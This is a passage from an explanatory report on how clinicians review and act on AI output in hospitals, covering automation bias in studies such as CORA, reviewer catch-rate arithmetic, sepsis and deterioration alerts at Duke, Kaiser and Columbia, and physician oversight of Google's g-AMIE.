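Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a system whose errors occurred naturally. The system, CORA, is an LLM that searches guidelines and textbooks and answers dermatology questions with citations. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

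Clinicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI advice. Across 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. The overall gain in accuracy does not show those 23 new errors.

The results were worse when CORA was wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA disagreed. Physicians who thought none of the citations supported CORA kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%). Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23 (35%). Physicians seem to have stopped checking CORA's answer when a citation looked supportive, even though citations are meant to help them check it.

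The percentages are imprecise because the numbers are so small. The causation could also run the other way, because a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged the citations more favorably. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations or include a group without them, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

### How often the AI was wrong

In most of these experiments, the researchers made the AI wrong much more often than a product in clinical use should be.

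| Task | AI outputs that were wrong | What happened when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 4 of 18 (22%), planted | Physicians caught about a third |
| Mammograms | 12 of 40 (30%), planted | Radiologists chose the right category 20% to 46% of the time, depending on experience |
| Diagnosis by AI-trained physicians | 3 of 6 (50%), planted | Scores across all six cases fell by 14 points |
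| Descriptions of breast scans | Half, planted | Right management in 45% (early-stage) and 89% (advanced) |
| Dermatology questions | About 1 in 8, the system's own | Physicians kept 65% of their right answers |

High error rates in experiments exaggerate the average harm. If advice is wrong in half of all cases and lowers performance by 28 points in each, the average loss is 14 points. If it is wrong in one case out of 20, the average loss is 1.4 points. But high error rates may also make doctors more vigilant than usual, because someone who has just spotted two mistakes will read the next recommendation with suspicion. Doctors may therefore catch a larger share of errors in an experiment than at work, where errors are rarer and the ward is busier.

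### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose a share *p* of AI drafts contains an error, and reviewers catch and correct a share *d* of the flawed drafts. The share of signed documents that contains an error is then *p*(1 − *d*). If doctors who write the documents themselves leave an error in a share *h* of them, AI drafting produces fewer flawed documents only when *p*(1 − *d*) is less than *h*, which means *d* must exceed 1 − *h*/*p*.

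In a hypothetical hospital, 20% of AI drafts contain an error, compared with 8% of the summaries that doctors write. The ratio *h*/*p* is 0.4, so reviewers must catch more than 60% of the flawed drafts to leave fewer flawed summaries than doctors would produce themselves. Out of 1,000 AI drafts, 200 contain an error. A reviewer who catches exactly 60% corrects 120 and leaves 80, the same number as if doctors had written all 1,000 summaries.

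If reviewers at this hospital caught only a third of the flawed drafts, as the physicians did in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, 133 flawed summaries would remain. With such reviewers, the LLM could make errors in no more than 12% of drafts if the final summaries were to be as safe as the doctors' own. By this count, an LLM that made errors in fewer than 8% of drafts would be safer than the doctors even if nobody reviewed its work.

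A better LLM lowers the catch rate that reviewers need to reach. If *p* falls from 20% to 10%, they need to catch only 20% of the flawed drafts. They may read less carefully once errors become rare, but the hospital still benefits as long as they catch at least 20%.

This calculation assumes that reviewers never introduce errors of their own. It also requires *h* to be counted in the same way as *p*, and after any checking a doctor's own summary normally receives. Comparing unedited AI drafts with an ideal summary would make the AI look worse than it is.

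The formula also treats a misspelt ward name and a missing allergy as equally bad. Suppose that 20 of the 200 flawed drafts in the invented hospital contain a severe error and 180 contain a minor one. Reviewers catch 126 of the minor errors, because many are visible on the page, but only four of the severe ones, because most of those are omissions. They have caught 130 of the 200, or 65%, and so passed the 60% test. Suppose also that a tenth of the doctors' own errors are severe:

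| Flawed summaries per 1,000 | AI draft, reviewed | Written by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Minor error | 54 | 72 |
| Severe error | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 70 | 80 |

The hospital would have fewer flawed summaries but twice as many dangerous ones. To avoid this, it should calculate *p*, *d* and *h* separately for each level of severity and then decide how many minor errors it would accept to prevent a severe one. That decision is a value judgement, and the hospital should make it before seeing the results.

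### Why counting edits does not help

Hospitals rarely know *d*. They usually know how often clinicians change a draft, because the software records it, but a high revision rate is easily mistaken for careful checking. The Taipei revision rates, for example, do not show whether nurses removed errors or reworded sentences that were already correct. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, in which researchers commonly measured how much text clinicians changed and how long the messages were.

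A low revision rate can also mean either that the summaries were accurate or that reviewers missed errors. The NYU residents changed AI summaries less than doctors' summaries, yet senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI versions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* quotes the study's lead author, William Small, warning that AI can convince clinicians that what it shows them is correct.

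To measure *d*, a hospital has to know which drafts contained errors before the review. Independent clinicians could compare a random sample of drafts with the record, then check which errors remained in the signed versions. If they found errors in 40 drafts and 25 still had them after signing, *d* would be 15 out of 40, or 38%. This is slow, which is presumably why hospitals count edits instead.

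### Links, explanations and a first opinion

NYU responded to its study by linking every fact in an AI summary to the note it came from. Links make it much quicker to find the source and should help a doctor who already has a doubt. They can't reveal an omission, because a missing fact has no link. Results from Chanda and colleagues suggest that a link can also reassure a doctor who has not really checked it. If Mr Dalby's draft attributes his fast pulse to pain and links to a note about both, the link will look right at a glance, even if the note also mentions a possible leak. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should show whether a source proves the statement or only covers the same subject.

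AI explanations sometimes help clinicians and sometimes mislead them. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either unaided or with an LLM's answer in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy the most over the unaided group, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Sánchez warns that explanations generated after the software has answered may not reflect how it reached that answer, so a persuasive one can increase trust without helping the doctor judge whether the answer is right.

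Another common suggestion is that doctors should form their own judgement before they see the AI's. The physicians in the CORA study did this for every question, but they abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where CORA contradicted it. Answering first might still help, but Chanda and colleagues could not tell because they had no group who saw CORA's answer first.

To form a full judgement before reading a drafted summary, a doctor would have to write the summary herself, so the draft would save no time. She could instead jot down the three or four things the summary must include before opening the draft. For Mr Dalby, these might be the allergy, the pending culture and the surgeon's worry. This would give her specific items to look for, much as listing the facts first helped the LLMs that Fox and colleagues tested. Whether it works for doctors is unknown.

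### Warnings and lists of missing facts

Software could also direct the reviewer's attention to the passages most likely to be wrong. The closest test is a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice was deliberately wrong in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and an accuracy score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each accuracy score was an average from three LLMs of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

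This is the best evidence for any of the remedies because the researchers tested the remedy itself and assigned it at random. But the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to large, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The colours also applied to whole recommendations rather than to passages in a document. If all three LLMs make the same mistake, the light will be green, and the doctor may check less than she would have without the light.

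Warnings are also more useful when errors are common. If a warning light turns red for 80% of wrong statements and 10% of right ones, about nine in ten red lights are justified when half of the statements are wrong, as in the trial. When only 2% are wrong, about one in seven red lights is justified, and doctors may start to ignore them.

To help clinicians catch omissions, the software has to list what might be missing. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that compares a hospital summary with the patient's record and ranks the likely omissions. Two clinicians each reviewed its top ten suggestions for 25 AI-written summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of the ten suggestions per summary, and both confirmed 2.84. A tool that prompted an LLM to find the omissions did worse, with averages of 3.32 and 0.68.

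A list like this gives the doctor ten short questions to answer instead of the open question of what is missing. But both clinicians judged more than four of the ten suggestions to be false alarms, and the doctor has to read those too. The clinicians also often disagreed with each other. The evaluation shows that the tool can find omissions, but not that doctors who use it sign better summaries. The surgeon's worry about the join is not in the record, so the tool could not have suggested it.

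### Planted errors and time to read

Airport security software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into an X-ray of a harmless bag to see whether the screener notices. A hospital could similarly plant errors in AI drafts. This would measure *d* directly, give reviewers feedback, and make errors common enough to be worth looking for. The software would have to remove any planted error that the doctor missed before the document reached anyone else. Otherwise the test could put a false allergy into Mr Dalby's record, which would be worse than not testing at all. Planted errors might also differ from real ones. Researchers have used them in experiments, but there seems to be no published trial of their use as a routine safeguard on wards.

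Protected time for review is an obvious remedy, but no direct evidence supports it. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) attributes careless signing to schedules and productivity targets. A hospital that uses the time saved by AI drafts to book more patients is assuming that the drafts are right, because checking them properly can use up that time. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and concluded that physicians may spend more time editing AI replies than they would have spent writing their own (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026).

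More time alone may not be enough for clinicians to catch errors. The NYU residents had 13 minutes per patient, probably more than most doctors get on a busy ward, and still left more inaccuracies in the AI versions.

### Skills that reviewers may lose

A reviewer needs to be able to do the task without the software, at least well enough to recognise a bad result. If doctors lose that ability through lack of practice, *d* will fall, and they will be less prepared for system outages.

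The main evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez recounts that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months beforehand and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards, a drop of about one patient in every 17 examined.

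van Zyl calls this the first real-world documentation of skill loss caused by AI. Sánchez is more cautious, with good reason. The study compared two periods without a control group, so the patients may have differed. Doctors may, for example, have used the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients in the group examined without it. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the prompts they had grown used to were absent, which could be easier to reverse. Sánchez found no other direct evidence, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts or occurs in other specialties.

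The colonoscopy result may not apply to handovers, since finding a growth on a screen is quite different from summarising a patient's stay, but there is a plausible way it could. Writing a summary makes a doctor read the record and decide what matters, and she needs that same knowledge to notice what a draft has left out. Van Zyl worries most about trainees, who may never acquire skills their seniors already have. A hospital could test this by having some junior doctors write a share of their summaries unaided, then comparing how many planted omissions they and their colleagues catch a year later.

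## How an automated warning becomes action on the ward

Monitoring software can detect a patient's decline before the staff do, but the patient benefits only if someone treats him in time. The software calculates a risk score and, if the score reaches a threshold, alerts a particular person, who examines the patient or asks a colleague to. If the patient looks ill, someone must then reach a clinician authorised to order treatment. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials, points out that the benefit may depend on this whole pathway, not just on the algorithm's accuracy.

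Suppose Mr Dalby's pulse on the fourth day reads 87, then 92, 107 and 125 over six hours. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, gives this series as an example in an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*. Only the last reading would set off an ordinary alarm. A model can combine the trend with the nurse's notes and the patient's history, so it might raise a warning at 107. If someone then orders a scan for a leak, it could happen a couple of hours earlier.

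### Setting the threshold

Duke University's hospital built Sepsis Watch to find emergency patients with sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), who helped develop the system, describe it in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. Every hour, Sepsis Watch estimates each patient's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Patients who score above 60% appear in red on an iPad. Only 20% of the patients flagged at that threshold had or developed sepsis, so the score is not a literal probability. A higher threshold would have caused fewer false alarms but missed more patients or flagged them later.

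On an average day in the pilot, seven patients were at high risk and another 14 already met the criteria, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. If the 20% figure held, one or two of the seven would have turned out to have sepsis. A nurse can cope with five or six false alarms a day, as long as they don't all interrupt the people treating patients.

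Duke's earlier alert appeared as a pop-up in the electronic record. It fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86% of the notifications, and patient outcomes did not improve. This is alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop responding to warnings because so few of them are useful. It makes true warnings less effective too, because a nurse who has closed 50 pop-ups about a patient will probably close the next one without reading it.

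Duke's clinicians thought that most failures in treating sepsis came from poor follow-up rather than from failure to detect it. An American quality measure requires staff to complete dozens of steps in the six hours after they detect sepsis, and much of Sepsis Watch was designed to track whether they had done so.

### Choosing who receives the warning

Hospitals differ in who receives an automated warning. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied a sepsis alert that appears to emergency nurses in San Diego. An older British system removed at least one step by sending abnormal vital signs straight to the rapid response team, the specialist staff who treat deteriorating patients. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) found that notifications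 to the team rose from 405 to 524 after two ward areas adopted the system. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. The study compared patients before and after the change and had no comparison wards without the system over the same period, so other changes in care could explain the fall.

Duke chose a rapid response nurse to receive the warnings from Sepsis Watch. The nurse had to phone the emergency physician about every patient who was at high risk or already met the criteria for sepsis, but could not diagnose sepsis or start treatment. The nurse had to make this call before moving the patient to the list for treatment or the list of patients the physician had decided not to treat. The physicians did not see the app themselves and received its warnings only through these calls.

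### How Duke's nurses made the calls work

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied the system in use, in fieldwork that included 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. In the resulting report, *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins argue that the software disrupted working relationships at the hospital and that nurses did most of the "repair work" needed to make it useful. They consider this work hidden and undervalued.

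Rank caused some of the difficulty. In *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, Hao (2023) quotes a nurse's reaction to learning that nurses would be calling senior emergency doctors: "Are you kidding me?" The nurses and doctors often did not know each other. Some doctors, busy with broken bones and psychiatric emergencies, did not think the hospital had a sepsis problem and found the calls a nuisance.

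The nurses also had little to tell the doctors. They were calling about patients they had not seen, according to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*. The model's scores came without reasons, so the nurses could not give a proper answer when a doctor asked why a patient was at risk. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes one of the nurses, Dina Sarro, as saying that she "wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm".

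They found ways to make the calls more welcome. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, they used what they knew of the teams' schedules. Hao reports that they decided to make one call a day about several high-risk patients, timed for when the doctors were least busy.

Grouping cases into one daily call probably made the doctors more willing to listen, but it is hard to reconcile with the purpose of an hourly score. At Duke, patients who developed sepsis did so an average of about two hours after admission. A patient whom the software flagged an hour after the daily call could develop sepsis long before the next one. Sendak and colleagues describe a call about each patient, so the nurses may have grouped only the less urgent cases. If they grouped every case, they gave up much of the early warning to keep the doctors' cooperation.

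Hospital managers believed that Sepsis Watch had greatly improved care, and Hao reports large falls in deaths, but these accounts were anecdotal and came before the registered trial had results. Elish and Watkins wonder whether the calls helped mainly by reminding doctors about sepsis. If so, regular phone calls without an algorithm might have worked as well. Duke could have tested this by having nurses make reminder calls in some weeks without seeing the scores.

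### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, an American health plan with its own hospitals, added a screening step before alerts reach the ward. *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (Kaiser Permanente, 2020) describes the programme, called the Advance Alert Monitor, at 21 hospitals in northern California. Software scans patient records every hour for people at significant risk of declining in the next 12 hours. A nurse in an off-site regional team reads the flagged patient's record and decides whether the hospital needs to act. If so, the nurse contacts the local rapid response team, which carries out a structured assessment and agrees a plan with the patient's physician.

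The hospitals started the programme at different times between 2016 and 2019. This allowed Kaiser's researchers, led by Gabriel Escobar, to compare 15,487 patients who reached the alert threshold in hospitals running the programme with 28,462 who would have reached it in hospitals that were not. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The unadjusted figures imply a reduction of about 23%, so the groups differed from the start.

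This is good evidence for a programme of this size, although it did not come from a randomised trial. Because hospitals joined gradually, the comparison patients tended to be treated at earlier dates, so general improvements in care over time could explain some of the difference.

The study cannot show how much the algorithm contributed, because comparison patients had no active alert, no remote nurse reading their records and no structured assessment in response. A simpler score might have worked as well with the same nurses, and this one might have had no effect if it had only triggered a pop-up. Kaiser credits the workflow and the collaboration between staff as well as the software. A hospital that bought only the algorithm would have no reason to expect the same 16% reduction in deaths.

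The screening was supposed to spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions, but some still get many. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse on a Kaiser rapid response team, told Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* in early 2026 that about half of the central team's alerts were false positives. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. (Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests its tools and that care teams make the decisions.)

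Mitchell's figure is one nurse's estimate, and a patient who looks well at the bedside may still decline within the 12 hours that the score covers. Even if he is right that half of Kaiser's alarms are false, that is much lower than the four in five at Duke's threshold. But each false alarm at Kaiser is more disruptive, because a nurse has to leave one patient to examine another.

### At the bedside

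Most alerts that reach a nurse do not lead to treatment. *Outcomes of Vital Sign Monitoring of an Acute Surgical Cohort* followed surgical patients, the group to which Mr Dalby belongs, who wore sensors that measured heart rate, breathing and temperature. The sensors generated 78 alerts about 46 of the patients. The study describes 58 of them as "actioned", though for 13 of these the action was none:

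| What staff did | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Repeated the full set of observations | 19 |
| Took no action | 13 |
| Reviewed the patient and found him or her well | 10 |
| Reattached the electrodes | 8 |
| Started the hospital's sepsis pathway | 5 |
| Referred the patient to a senior clinician | 3 |

Eight of the 58 alerts, or about one in seven, led to the sepsis pathway or a senior clinician. Another eight led only to reattaching the sensor. A doctor receiving these alerts directly would have had to phone or walk to the ward to sort them, so the nurse's visit saved time overall. The researchers also noted that poor staffing and sudden changes to nurses' routines were obstacles.

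A warning can also lead to the wrong treatment if staff skip the examination. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman with very low blood pressure who triggered a sepsis flag as she arrived. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, which the hospital's protocol called for. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and refused, because her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid and it might collect in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument instead prescribed a drug to raise her blood pressure.

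She may well have been at risk of sepsis, as the flag indicated. But the protocol attached to the flag turned that risk into a treatment order, and Hart's examination showed that the order was dangerous for her. He had no authority to choose another treatment, but she got one quickly because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

### A score built from nurses' worry

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research on what triggers this worry in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, hoping to help nurses put it into words and get help sooner. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* describes nurses who struggle to justify their concern when the vital signs look normal or an existing score has not reached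 its threshold.

CONCERN, an early warning system developed at Columbia University, uses signs of this worry in the patient's record. A worried nurse tends to check the patient more often, at unusual times, and to add comments to the chart. Other staff rarely look at those comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, and an electronic record has no equivalent of clipping coloured paper to the front of a patient's notes. CONCERN turns the pattern of checks and comments into an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see.

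Columbia's researchers tested CONCERN in a randomised trial with about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units in two health systems. They assigned whole units, rather than individual patients, to CONCERN or usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that patients' stays were more than half a day shorter on average, and that CONCERN identified deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods.

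Random assignment makes this trial stronger evidence than the Kaiser study, but there are reasons for caution. The number of units (74) matters more than the number of admissions (60,000), since a few units with unusually sick patients could skew the comparison. The team that developed CONCERN also led the trial. A fall in deaths of around 40% is surprisingly large for a displayed risk score, so other hospitals should try to repeat the result before relying on the exact figure.

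Patients monitored by CONCERN were also about 25% more likely to go to intensive care. One aim in the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, was to reduce unanticipated transfers to intensive care. More transfers may be a good sign if they happened earlier and saved lives, but they also use scarce beds. At Kaiser, intensive-care admissions fell from 20.9% to 17.7%.

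The trial supports the value of human judgement, because CONCERN depends on nurses noticing changes and acting on them. It also shows that software can replace part of what used to need a conversation, by passing nurses' concern on to doctors automatically. If Mr Dalby's night nurse is worried about him and starts taking his pulse every hour, his score could rise without her having to persuade a doctor on the phone. At Duke, by contrast, nurses had to pass the software's warnings on to doctors themselves.

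CONCERN can show that a nurse is worried but not what about. A doctor who saw Mr Dalby's score rise would still have to ask the nurse, or examine him, to learn whether the problem was his abdomen or his chest. The surgeon's worry about the join, which nobody wrote down, would not affect the score unless the nurse heard about it and checked him more often. A nurse with too many patients may be just as worried but have no time for extra checks, and Mr Dalby would then appear to be at lower risk. If hospitals let sensors and AI drafts replace nurses' own charting, the signal could weaken further.

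### Sepsis alerts, then and now

The best-known sepsis model came from Epic, the health records supplier. Scientific American recounts that many American hospitals adopted it before evaluations found it substantially less accurate than marketed. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes and that its second version performs better. The episode is a good reason to test a model locally, though it is weak evidence of how newer models perform.

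The overall results for sepsis alerts are more favourable. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies that measured deaths and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). It found no clear difference in admissions to intensive care. As at Kaiser, the training and new routines that hospitals tend to introduce with an alert may explain part of the reduction.

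Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports a 2024 study in New York in which real-time alerts for general deterioration made escalation of care 43% more likely and were associated with fewer deaths. Duke's deterioration model for intermediate-care units has been live since May 2025 and updates every 20 minutes. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that the model performed well in a year of testing, which shows that its predictions were accurate but not that patients did better. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a South Korean trial that will introduce the warning system in stages across several hospitals. The trial has no results yet, and the paper's listed affiliations include the vendor VUNO.

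### The work that alerts add

Nurses' accounts from late 2026 suggest that faster scoring has not made the response easier. Goettl told Hagland that developers sometimes give nurses tools that nurses did not help design, and that a new tool may make their work harder. He wants a triage nurse involved in any redesign of triage because she knows what happens when an alert arrives during an assessment.

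*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, describes a night shift through Susan, a fictional composite of real nurses. She is checking one patient when a remote "virtual nurse", whose name and location she never learns, sends her to another who is at risk of falling. Later she looks for errors in AI-written summaries and orders. A composite account cannot show how common such interruptions are, but it does show how a warning about one patient can interrupt the care of another, who has no alert and does not appear in the results of mortality studies.

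Alerts are also harder to handle for someone who doesn't know the patient. A Quebec nurse who monitored patients at home said she "just did the bare minimum" with alerts from colleagues' patients (*Implementation of a Multidevice Telemonitoring Program for Home-Based Nursing Care in Quebec*). Hospital nurses take over colleagues' patients at every change of shift. If an alert sounds ten minutes before a nurse's shift ends, she may assume that her colleague will deal with it, while her colleague may assume that she already has.

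*Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* recommends that the incoming nurse see which alerts occurred, what the bedside check found, what staff did and when the next check is due. Each alert would have a status, such as acknowledged, assessed, escalated or resolved. The recommendation is expert opinion from a different specialty, but it suits any ward and adds little work if the software fills in most of the information.

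### Which human steps earned their time

The bedside examination added the most information beyond the score. It revealed the loose electrodes, the patients who were well and the dialysis catheter. It takes time, and half the visits may be unnecessary, but without it the hospital would be treating patients based on the score alone.

Duke's phone calls are a more mixed case. The nurses got busy doctors to make a decision about each patient and then followed up on the treatment, which the earlier pop-ups had failed to achieve. But the calls also delayed the information. The nurse had not seen the patient and could not explain the score, so a well-designed message could have given the doctor the same information. Saving up calls for a quiet moment made the delay longer. CONCERN's results suggest that a hospital can sometimes do without such a go-between, at least when the score already reflects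 the judgement of a nurse who knows the patient.

The effect of Kaiser's remote nurses is the hardest to judge, because nobody has published a comparison of the programme with and without them. They can dismiss an alert that the record easily explains, which saves someone a trip to the bedside, but none of these studies timed each step, so the delay they add is unknown. They also rely on the record, as the software does. A remote nurse who opened Mr Dalby's record would find a routine operation and a note attributing his pulse to pain, and might reasonably decide not to call.

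## When human approval improves a decision and when it can be dropped

An alert leaves the decision to the clinician who receives it. Other systems propose a diagnosis or treatment for a clinician to approve or reject. Requiring her approval can improve the outcome if she stops a wrong proposal, or worsen it if she overrules a right one. A hospital that counts only the errors its clinicians catch will overestimate how much approval helps.

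### Advice that waits for a physician

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a guardrailed version of Google's conversational diagnostic system AMIE that interviews patients but is not allowed to advise them. g-AMIE asks by text about symptoms, past illnesses and medicines, and forms a provisional list of diagnoses. It then asks further questions to choose between them, summarises the conversation and invites the patient to correct the summary. A second AI agent screens each message before the patient sees it and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice. Finally, g-AMIE writes a structured note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.

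Later, a primary-care physician opens the case and sees the transcript, the note and the draft message. She can edit the note and the message, and must then either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no advice until the physician decides. Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight, because the physician doesn't have to be present during the interview.

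In the test, actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. They repeated each case with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary-care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews, and independent physicians rated the results.

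| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the interview | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Share of listed warning signs covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Ranked the correct diagnosis first (scored by an AI) | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Raters approved of the overall quality after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |

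Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation did in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer.

The comparison put the clinicians at a disadvantage because they had no training in interviewing by text or in withholding advice. Physicians in particular learn to form a diagnosis as they ask questions. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. They also declare that they all work for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

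The effect of the reviewers' edits is the most useful result for deciding whether to keep approval. Their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The same reviewers' edits to the early-career physicians' notes improved the diagnoses in 12 cases. Weaker notes have more room for improvement, so this difference doesn't mean that the reviewers took more care over the physicians' notes.

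Reviewers checked more than the diagnosis. They improved g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up and corrected its factual errors. In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. A reviewer can catch that kind of error by reading the transcript. But the independent raters thought that reviewers had edited the message to the patient inappropriately in 43% of the g-AMIE cases.

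### When approval raises accuracy

Suppose a share *a* of an AI system's outputs is right. A clinician who must approve them corrects a share *r* of the wrong outputs and wrongly overrides a share *o* of the right ones. Accuracy after approval is then *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*r*. Approval raises accuracy only if the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce, meaning (1 − *a*)*r* > *a·o*.

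Unlike the earlier calculation for handover drafts, this one compares reviewed outputs with the same outputs unreviewed, and lets reviewers make mistakes.

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system makes 1,000 antibiotic recommendations, and 900 are right. The doctors who must approve them correct 40 of the 100 wrong ones. If they also override 3% of the right ones, they introduce 27 errors, and accuracy rises from 90% to 91.3%. If they override 6%, they introduce 54 errors, and accuracy falls to 88.6%. Accuracy stays at 90% if they override about 4.4%.

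As the AI improves, approval becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone. If 99% of the recommendations were right and doctors still corrected 40% of the wrong ones, approval would reduce accuracy once doctors wrongly overrode more than about 0.4% of the right ones. A doctor who wrongly overrides 1% of the right recommendations would therefore make this system less accurate, even though the same doctor would improve a system that is right 90% of the time.

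Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, though. Suppose the doctors override 6% of the right recommendations, but each of these overrides leads only to a phone call to the microbiologist. Suppose also that one of the 40 wrong recommendations they rescue would have given Mr Dalby a penicillin. The hospital should keep their approval even though it lowers accuracy to 88.6%. With 54 needless overrides and 40 rescues, approval is worthwhile if the average rescue prevents at least 1.35 times as much harm as the average needless override causes.

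The calculation also leaves out what happens after a clinician rejects a proposal. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested this by replaying hospital records to AI systems one step at a time and responding to each system's first error. A bare instruction to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the errors, while a correction that named the problem, the right action and the reason fixed 73.6%. But within the next two steps, the systems made a new, potentially unsafe decision after 30.2% of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare instructions.

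A doctor who finds a penicillin in Mr Dalby's draft orders should write why it is wrong instead of clicking "reject", and then read the whole revised order. The new version might leave out penicillin but contain a wrong dose.

### AI alone, doctors alone, and both together

Researchers can test the effect of approval by comparing AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together. In most recent results, clinicians do better with AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone.

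The dermatology study of CORA, the LLM that answers with citations, provides enough detail to estimate *r* and *o*. Its physicians chose their own answers rather than formally approving CORA's, but the arithmetic is the same. CORA was wrong on about one question in eight, so alone it would have scored about 87.5%, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who had seen its answers. In the roughly 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, physicians finished with the right answer about 31 times, so *r* was about a third. In the other 644, they finished with a wrong answer about 67 times, mostly because they kept their own first choice, so *o* was about 10%. They would have needed to keep *o* below 5% to beat CORA.

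Other trials had similar results. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) gave clinicians an AI opinion either before or after they formed their own. Goh et al. (2024) gave physicians access to GPT-4, an LLM now several generations old.

| Study | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, dermatology questions | 71% | 83% | About 88% |
| Everett and colleagues, written cases | 75% | 85% (AI first) or 82% (AI second) | 90% |
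| Goh and colleagues, written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in a wider review that pooled 106 experiments, many outside medicine. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination was more likely to help when people alone did better than the AI alone.

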